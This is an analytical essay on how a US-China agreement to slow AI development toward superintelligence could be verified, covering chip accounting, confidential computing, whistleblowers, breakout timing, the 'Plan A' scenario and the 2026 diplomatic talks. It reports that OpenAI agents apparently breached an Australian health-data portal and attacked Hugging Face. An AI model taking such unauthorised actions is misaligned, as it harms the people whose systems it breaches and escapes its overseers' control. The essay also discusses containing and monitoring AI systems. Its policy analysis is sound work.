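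A complete halt is therefore the easiest option to verify but the hardest to accept, because companies use the same chips to serve their customers. Switching off every cluster whose use is uncertain could interrupt services that millions of people rely on. Slowing the connections instead would reduce the disruption by letting existing models keep running. That would work best while those models are too weak to do much AI research by themselves. MIRI's team thought they still were in August 2025, but warned that monitoring would become harder, and perhaps impossible, as models improved. By September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude led about a quarter of its AI research and development. If running existing models can produce the next advance, inspectors who look only for training will miss it.

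Dario Amodei's proposal for slower development depends on the less mature methods, because a slower pace leaves most chips running. One way to check those chips is to account for all their work. The owner declares each job and saves intermediate results. Inspectors rerun randomly chosen parts on a trusted computer to see whether the results match. They then compare the total declared work with how much the chips could have done, which they estimate from power use.

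This bookkeeping would have to be very accurate. At the speed used above, 10,000 chips can do about 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. If inspectors couldn't account for a tenth of that, the missing computation would be enough for a run at MIRI's limit. At a site with 100,000 chips, a missing one percent would be enough. The biggest declared data centres might therefore be better places to hide forbidden work than small secret ones. Baker and colleagues accept that methods based on samples and estimates may not distinguish small violations from statistical noise.

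Security features inside the chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. Secure boot, which already exists, lets a chip run only approved system software, and that software could log everything the chip does. MIRI's team cites an estimate that new features able to withstand capable governments would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions could be ready in months. Companies would then have to manufacture new chips or refit old ones.

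Devices outside the chips could arrive much sooner. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install them after only several months of concentrated work. The two countries could also manufacture simple devices together, using older technology that both understand. Nobody can examine the whole structure of a leading AI chip without destroying it, so each country would have trouble confirming that the other's chips contained no hidden functions.

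Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, are more cautious. They found a plausible answer to every technical difficulty they identified, but they expect that determined governments could get around both kinds of hardware until researchers make substantial progress and other teams try to break the results. The months that Harack and colleagues mention would be enough to install devices, but probably not to become confident in them.

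### Protecting secrets during the inspection

An inspector who can see everything a data centre does can also steal from it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where Harack works, observes that a method of checking might be acceptable for road traffic data but impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula. AI companies' training methods and model weights are secrets of this kind. If inspectors copied them for a rival government, they would speed up the competition that the inspections were meant to stop.

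MIRI's draft relies mostly on rules for the inspectors. A developer planning a run above 10²² FLOP would have to show them all its code and data. The inspectors would read these under supervision, with a log of what they had opened, and could not take storage devices away. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. The technical body would also pass everything it learned to both governments unfiltered.

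American and Chinese companies seem unlikely to show their best methods to the other country's officials on these terms. The moratorium would make this somewhat easier, because runs of that size could use only techniques from an approved list and so might contain few new secrets. But the inspected data centres would still hold the stronger models that companies had built before the agreement. The draft allows more automatic monitoring and less foreign access at military and intelligence sites. Countries that received fewer inspections than others would probably face complaints about unfairness.

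Harack and colleagues propose a technical solution that would let one side check the other's work without seeing it:

1. While the declared chips work, hardware that both sides have inspected turns the code, data and model into short strings called cryptographic commitments. Nobody can work out the original from the string, but any change to the original would change the string.
2. The owner later sends the original, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard together.
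3. Computers there calculate the strings again. If they match, the owner has sent the real material.
4. The computers then run the agreed checks and release only the result, such as whether a training run stayed below the limit.

This would expose a false declaration without revealing the model. It would not detect work on chips outside the system, so inspectors would still have to count chips and search for hidden sites. Each side might want to keep some tests secret so that the other couldn't prepare for them, but the model's owner would then worry that a test was copying the model. Allowing the computers to release only a pass or a fail would reduce this danger, because so little information could get out.

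Parts of the system already exist. Some leading chips offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their private data without either seeing the other's. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology organisation. The pilot shows that a government body can test a company's model without possessing it. But the participants were cooperating, and Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions of the technology. The neutral data centre would be a bigger step, because two hostile governments would have to trust the same building, equipment and guards. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) still describes credible inspection that exposes no secrets as something new tools could make possible.

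Military secrecy is a smaller obstacle to verifying a moratorium on superintelligence than to verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of such rules even after five years of work, since armies don't want foreign inspectors examining their drones. Inspectors checking a moratorium could concentrate on large data centres instead. Governments could make these inspections easier now, at little cost, by not building AI data centres next to sensitive military equipment.

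### Checking research that needs few chips

Better algorithms reduce the compute a dangerous model would need, so MIRI's draft also restricts research into more capable general AI, more efficient training and better AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Counting chips would be little help in checking compliance with these research limits, because a small team could make an important discovery with ordinary computers. Satellites would not detect the work either.

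The draft therefore relies on monitoring researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 of them and that perhaps a few hundred are essential to building the most advanced models. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted subjects and track where they worked. Auditors from both countries would work inside organisations whose projects came close to restricted work. If dozens of experts on training methods suddenly left their jobs and stopped answering messages, an intelligence agency would have good reason to investigate.

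Whistleblowers could expose forbidden research and hidden chips. Under the draft, countries could not dismiss, prosecute or threaten people who reported a violation in good faith. Confidentiality agreements would not bind them, and other countries would offer asylum to them and their families. These protections matter because whistleblowers are most useful for detecting secret projects and small clusters, where other methods are weakest.

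Governments could start interviews and reporting channels almost immediately. Baker and colleagues count them among the methods that need the least new technology, but can't say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Better lie detectors might help, but governments could easily abuse them. Harack and colleagues would use evidence from personnel only to support other checks.

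The Soviet biological weapons programme is a discouraging precedent. The programme was large, yet the first senior scientist to defect, Vladimir Pasechnik, did not reach Britain until 1989, 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons. He had no protected way to report what he knew, and the treaty provided for no inspectors to act on it. MIRI's draft would provide such a channel and inspectors, but a Chinese researcher would still have to trust that her family could get out of the country before the authorities found out she had talked.

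## Would a verified agreement between the two countries hold?

In a trust dilemma, each country would rather stop but keeps racing because it fears the other won't stop. Reliable warning of cheating removes that reason to race. The United States could hold back, knowing that it would learn of a secret Chinese project early enough to restart its own, and China could do the same. People who think the race is inevitable often argue that neither country will stop because neither can trust the other. Reliable warning answers that argument, unless one government wants to dominate its rival.

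Inspectors would not have to catch every violation. They would have to expose a breakout, an attempt to reach the forbidden capability before others can respond, while there was still time to act:

detection time + response time < breakout time

Detection time runs from the first act of cheating until the other government is convinced of it. Response time covers arguing over the evidence, deciding what to do, and either restarting development or stopping the cheating. Breakout time is how long the cheating country needs to finish.

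To use invented numbers, suppose inspectors and spies have a 10 percent chance each month of discovering a secret project. If the other country needs six months to respond, it has to learn of the project at least six months before the project finishes.

| Time the secret project needs | Chance of discovery in time, 6-month response | Chance of discovery in time, 3-month response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 47% | 61% |
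| 2 years | 85% | 89% |
| 3 years | 96% | 97% |
| 5 years | 99.7% | 99.8% |

Even inspectors who had only a one-in-ten chance of detecting a project each month would almost certainly catch one that needed three years. If the project needed only one year, the odds would be about even. A quick response helps most when a project needs little time, so a country that signed an agreement would have good reason to plan its response in advance.

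Negotiators used this reasoning in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. They wanted Iran to need at least a year to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but the United States still left in 2018. A government can leave an agreement for other reasons even when good inspection shows that its rival isn't cheating.

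### Plan A

The most detailed attempt to imagine such an agreement over many years is *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from AI Futures Project. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. *AI 2040* calls this course Plan A and stresses that it is a recommendation, not a prediction.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Several alarming AI models convince an American president in the late 2020s that the situation is slipping out of control, and the president proposes joint regulation to China. Since the two governments do not trust each other, the agreement has to be worth keeping even for a country that expects the other to cheat as much as it can. It has three parts:

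1. The two governments take joint control of new chips. They order the few companies that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and auditors from both countries check the deliveries.
2. They find the existing chips, or 98.5 percent of them by the authors' estimate.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. The monitoring equipment would take one to two years to develop.

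Unlike MIRI's draft treaty, Plan A lets companies keep training and selling new models. Both countries observe a ceiling on capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as capable as the most brilliant people. Huge numbers of these systems then work on the alignment problem inside guarded data centres, with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Alexander accepts that these safeguards could not contain a superintelligence, so the plan postpones building one.

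He gives several reasons not to wait much longer than a decade or two. Arms agreements tend to collapse. The 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors miss could support a dangerous secret project, though the authors calculate that this would take more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would also make secret projects easier. And a world that waited for AI would remain exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics that AI might help prevent.

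The case that China would agree is fairly good. Beijing has its own reasons to fear social disruption and loss of control, and it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. America would be giving up its lead, so its agreement is harder to explain. In the scenario, other countries behave as they realistically might, including by cheating, while America makes only good decisions. The scenario therefore tests whether the agreement could survive Chinese dishonesty, but it assumes that America would not lose patience. Chinese negotiators who remember America's withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal would want to know what the next president might do.

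The agreement would also have to cover far more than data centres. Alexander imagines AI making the American economy grow by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would be about nine times larger, or (2.5 ÷ 2)¹⁰, and the United States could crush China without breaking the rules on AI. Plan A would address this by confining the fastest growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. Negotiators would then be bargaining over each country's share of future wealth, a much bigger subject than the size of training runs.

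The plan's last step comes around 2040, once researchers are certain that the AI systems are aligned. Both countries then give the systems the final say over such things as nuclear missiles, so that no ruler can start a war or stage a coup, while people continue to make ordinary policy. Many governments would find this harder to accept than inspections. It would solve the problem of enforcement, but only for governments already convinced that the systems were aligned, and a mistake at that point could not easily be reversed.

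### Hidden chips and better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute, so a secret project that is harmless when an agreement begins may become dangerous later. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months.

A simple calculation, separate from the one behind Plan A, shows how much this matters. Suppose that with the training methods available on the agreement's first day, a country would need all its chips to train a dangerous system in a reasonable time. If it has hidden 1.5 percent of them, it must wait until training needs 67 times less compute, which means the compute needed must halve about six times.

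| Compute needed halves every | Wait with 1.5% of chips hidden | Wait with 0.1% hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 4 years | 7 years |
| 16 months | 8 years | 13 years |
| 2 years | 12 years | 20 years |
| 4 years | 24 years | 40 years |

At the recent speed of progress, finding nearly all the missing chips would gain less than three years, while halving that speed would gain four. To be safe for a decade with 1.5 percent of chips hidden, the two countries would have to slow progress until the compute needed to build a given system halved only about every 20 months. It would take longer for a hidden laboratory to build the dangerous system if that system needed more compute than a whole country has today, and less time if the laboratory made its own discovery. An agreement that only counted chips would therefore slowly lose its value, even if nobody cheated on the count.

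Plan A includes measures to slow research into more efficient algorithms. Some critics want much stricter measures, including penalties for researchers who share new methods. Most progress in AI has come from people sharing their ideas, so such penalties could slow the field considerably. Outsiders would also find it harder to judge whether a system was safe. And if only the American and Chinese governments knew of an extremely efficient method, each could run it on hidden chips, and each would know that the other could too.

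Letting the legal industry grow gives countries some protection against domination by a secret project. If declared chips doubled every year and hidden ones did not increase, a hidden share of 1.5 percent would fall below 0.05 percent in five years. A secret project with 100,000 chips might achieve little against countries that had millions, along with strong AI systems to defend them, but it could be decisive in a world that had dismantled its AI chips. Having more chips would not protect countries, however, if a small hidden cluster could train a system that nobody could control.

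Alexander concedes that agreements of this kind become impossible once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous system, because anyone could be hiding that many. This is the most serious weakness in any agreement based on compute. It makes an indefinite moratorium much harder to sustain than a ten-year pause, and it means the parties would have to find a better arrangement before training becomes that easy.

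### What inspection gives away

Arms control has been rare, although countries could usually save money by agreeing not to arm. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). An agreement needs enough inspection to show that each side is complying, but inspection can also reveal where a country is weak. If one side needs more inspection than the other can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even when both want one. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War. In Iraq, American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, as he had feared.

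AI fits this pattern only in part, because a country can disclose where a data centre is without revealing much, but would reveal a great deal by disclosing the training methods used there. American and Soviet inspectors faced a similar difficulty with warheads. Under the strategic arms treaties, the host country could cover the warheads on a missile, and the inspectors counted the covered objects without seeing their design. Researchers have proposed neutral data centres and encrypted checks that would similarly let inspectors verify training runs without seeing the methods, if anyone can make them secure.

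Plan A instead removes the conflict between inspection and secrecy by giving up most of the secrets. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, discusses this "total research transparency" in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Everyone could see almost anything that a researcher at an AI company can see, including training code and the design of new models, and could run the same experiments. Model weights and customers' data would stay protected.

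Cotra thinks this would make regulation much simpler, because nobody yet knows which rules to write. Outsiders could learn what was dangerous by looking, and then see whether companies were still doing it. She contrasts this with her work on METR's report about the risk of losing control of AI, which a friend compared to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner whether he knew of any unlocked doors. METR had to send companies questions obviously connected to loss of control, so it was unlikely to find dangers it had not already thought of. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they liked.

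She also says that full openness would require governments to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and that the United States would lose a large part of its lead over China. She expects the world to settle for a weaker arrangement based on outside auditors. Her employer, METR, is developing that service and would gain from the weaker arrangement, so her preference for full openness is more convincing than it would be from a competitor.

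The American loss would also be permanent. If the agreement collapsed after a year, the United States could withdraw its chips from inspection, but China would still know everything its researchers had read. This conflicts with the plan's aim of being worthwhile even for a country that expects to be cheated. Openness would help secret projects as well, which could copy each new method the day someone published it. So the two governments would do better to begin with checks that reveal as little as possible, and open their research only after those checks had worked for some time. They would lose some of the early warning that Cotra wants, but the leading country could accept the agreement.

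### Treaties with inspectors and without them

The 1972 treaty on biological weapons did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected a violation could only complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989 and exposed the secret Soviet programme. When American and British experts then visited four Soviet sites in January 1991, their hosts had removed equipment and kept some rooms closed. Russia agreed to further visits in 1992, but these never reached its military laboratories. The treaty failed every part of the breakout condition, because detection was slow, nobody had planned a response, and a laboratory could make the forbidden weapon quickly.

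The record on nuclear weapons is better. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Inspectors carried out more than 300 before the pandemic interrupted inspections in 2020. Russia then refused to let inspectors return, and in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, it suspended its participation. The treaty expired in February 2026. New START and its predecessors had limited the two largest arsenals for about three decades. These treaties controlled weapons that both sides already had in large numbers, so a little cheating could not have changed the balance. A small violation of an AI agreement could matter far more if it led to superintelligence.

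The closest precedent for a hidden data centre is a violation that the United States caught in time. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty on missile defences forbade it. The Soviet government said it was for tracking satellites, but in 1989 admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the unfinished radar. Settling the dispute took six years, but the Soviet Union would have needed at least that long to build a missile defence that used the radar. Data centres are almost as conspicuous, but they are built much faster, so six years of diplomatic argument would be far too slow.

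Inspections have worked best on large objects that take years to build, and worst on research in small laboratories. Verifying a halt to very large training runs is like inspecting those large objects, while verifying a ban on discovering better algorithms is like inspecting small laboratories. An AI agreement would at first be more like the nuclear treaties, but would become more like the biological weapons treaty as training became cheaper.

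### Other countries and companies

An agreement between two countries can hold only while no other country can do what they have given up. Alexander says that Plan A does not strictly need other countries, because none could do much with AI on its own. They join as observers with very little say, and in return they get access to AI systems, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. His claim that they could do little alone is plausible while nearly all advanced chips come from a handful of factories. But Chinese developers have been renting chips abroad for years, so inspectors would need to enter data centres in places such as Malaysia from the beginning. That would require the host country's consent, and it could demand a lot in return.

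The United States is moving away from the offer Plan A would make. On 20 November 2026 Donald Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the country, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A country that could not host American data centres would have less to gain from joining an American agreement, and more reason to buy Chinese chips or build its own.

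Companies could break an agreement without their government's knowledge. Technology analyst Paul Triolo points out that before Washington and Beijing can warn each other of serious incidents, each needs a law requiring its companies to report them. They would also need technical staff and a shared threshold for what counts as serious. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, which quotes him, reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for health data.

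These accidents could easily wreck an agreement. OpenAI didn't work out that its own agents were probably responsible for the attack on Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. If the target had been a Chinese power company, Beijing would have spent that week wondering whether the United States had launched a cyberattack, and nobody in Washington would have known the answer. Reporting laws would shorten such a delay and are useful with or without a slowdown, so there is little reason to wait for a treaty before passing them.

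### Enforcement against a nuclear power

If inspectors found a secret project in China or the United States, nobody could safely send troops to close it. The other country could cut off supplies of chips and machines, sabotage the project, or resume its own development. Resuming is the least dangerous of these because it doesn't involve attacking anyone. It would also let a government that stopped because it feared falling behind keep up with the country that cheated.

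How a country could respond to cheating depends on what it has kept. Under Plan A, both countries still have working chips, trained staff and models just below the ceiling, so either could restart within weeks. But a government could also expel the inspectors and race openly with its declared chips. The other side would know immediately, and both would be racing again, with stronger models and less time than before. If the agreement instead required them to dismantle their chips, an open breakout would take years, but so would the response. Neither design is clearly safer, because keeping working chips deters secret cheating better but makes a sudden return to the race more likely.

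The two stocks of chips would also have to be roughly comparable. A country with ten times as much compute would have little to fear from the agreement's collapse because it could threaten to win any renewed race, so the agreement would give the weaker country little protection. China makes a related complaint about nuclear weapons. After Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration on nuclear risks in Shenzhen, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), called three-way arms negotiations unfair and unrealistic because China's arsenal is so much smaller. Beijing would probably object just as strongly to an AI agreement that froze the American lead in chips, and Washington would object to one that removed it.

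A government must also be willing to respond. North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors in December 2002, announced the next month that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested its first bomb in October 2006. The breach was public, and other countries had almost four years to act. They still did not stop the programme, because every forceful response looked worse than waiting. Restarting an AI project would be a much easier decision than bombing a reactor. But a government that had stopped because it feared losing control of AI would have to accept that danger again to respond to cheating, and its rival might cheat in the belief that it would not.

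### The talks of 2026

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but not about slowing it. They held their first dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time. During Xi's visit to the United States later that month, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another round of talks in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

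In a speech on 10 November, Scott Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about the countries' differences. Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened controls on Chinese access to chips, including chips rented abroad, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

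After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement. He presented this as one of the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Neither government has said what counts as a major operation, how much a person must do, or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

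This promise was probably easy to make because it requires both sides to give up so little. No general wants to lose command of his weapons, and a foreign inspector could hardly tell whether an officer had considered an AI system's recommendation or merely approved it. A limit on large training runs would be much easier to check, but both countries would have to give up much more to keep it. The agreement in Shenzhen shows that the two presidents can find a common interest in AI safety, but it gives their governments no practice in inspecting each other.

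On 20 November Trump went further and said that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", because superintelligence "may be too super". KJZZ notes that he gave no details. At the same press conference he repeated that whoever won the technology would win. Cui Fan, a trade professor quoted by Global Times, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly with China while keeping its own advantage. That aim would allow a hotline, and perhaps shared testing methods, but not the equal ceiling in Plan A.

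Amodei wants strong verification or very narrow limits before any slowdown that would use up the American lead. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, doubts that the two countries can agree to much of either. He said the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most they can achieve for now, partly because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. He still considers talks worthwhile because they could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

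McGuire's doubt is political, but time is also short. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, as Plan A assumes, equipment that takes one or two years to develop could be ready soon enough if governments paid for it now. Harack and colleagues expect it to take five years to develop ways of checking detailed rules, which would be too long, so the countries would have to start with a crude halt at the largest data centres and improve the inspections while it lasted. Paying for the equipment commits neither government to a slowdown, but without the equipment Amodei's condition could not be met, even if politicians wanted an agreement.

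The two governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who led the first round, are also their countries' chief trade negotiators, and preparations for the second went through the trade negotiations. This gives AI the attention of two powerful officials, but it also means a quarrel over tariffs, chips or rare earths could end the AI talks before they get to inspection.
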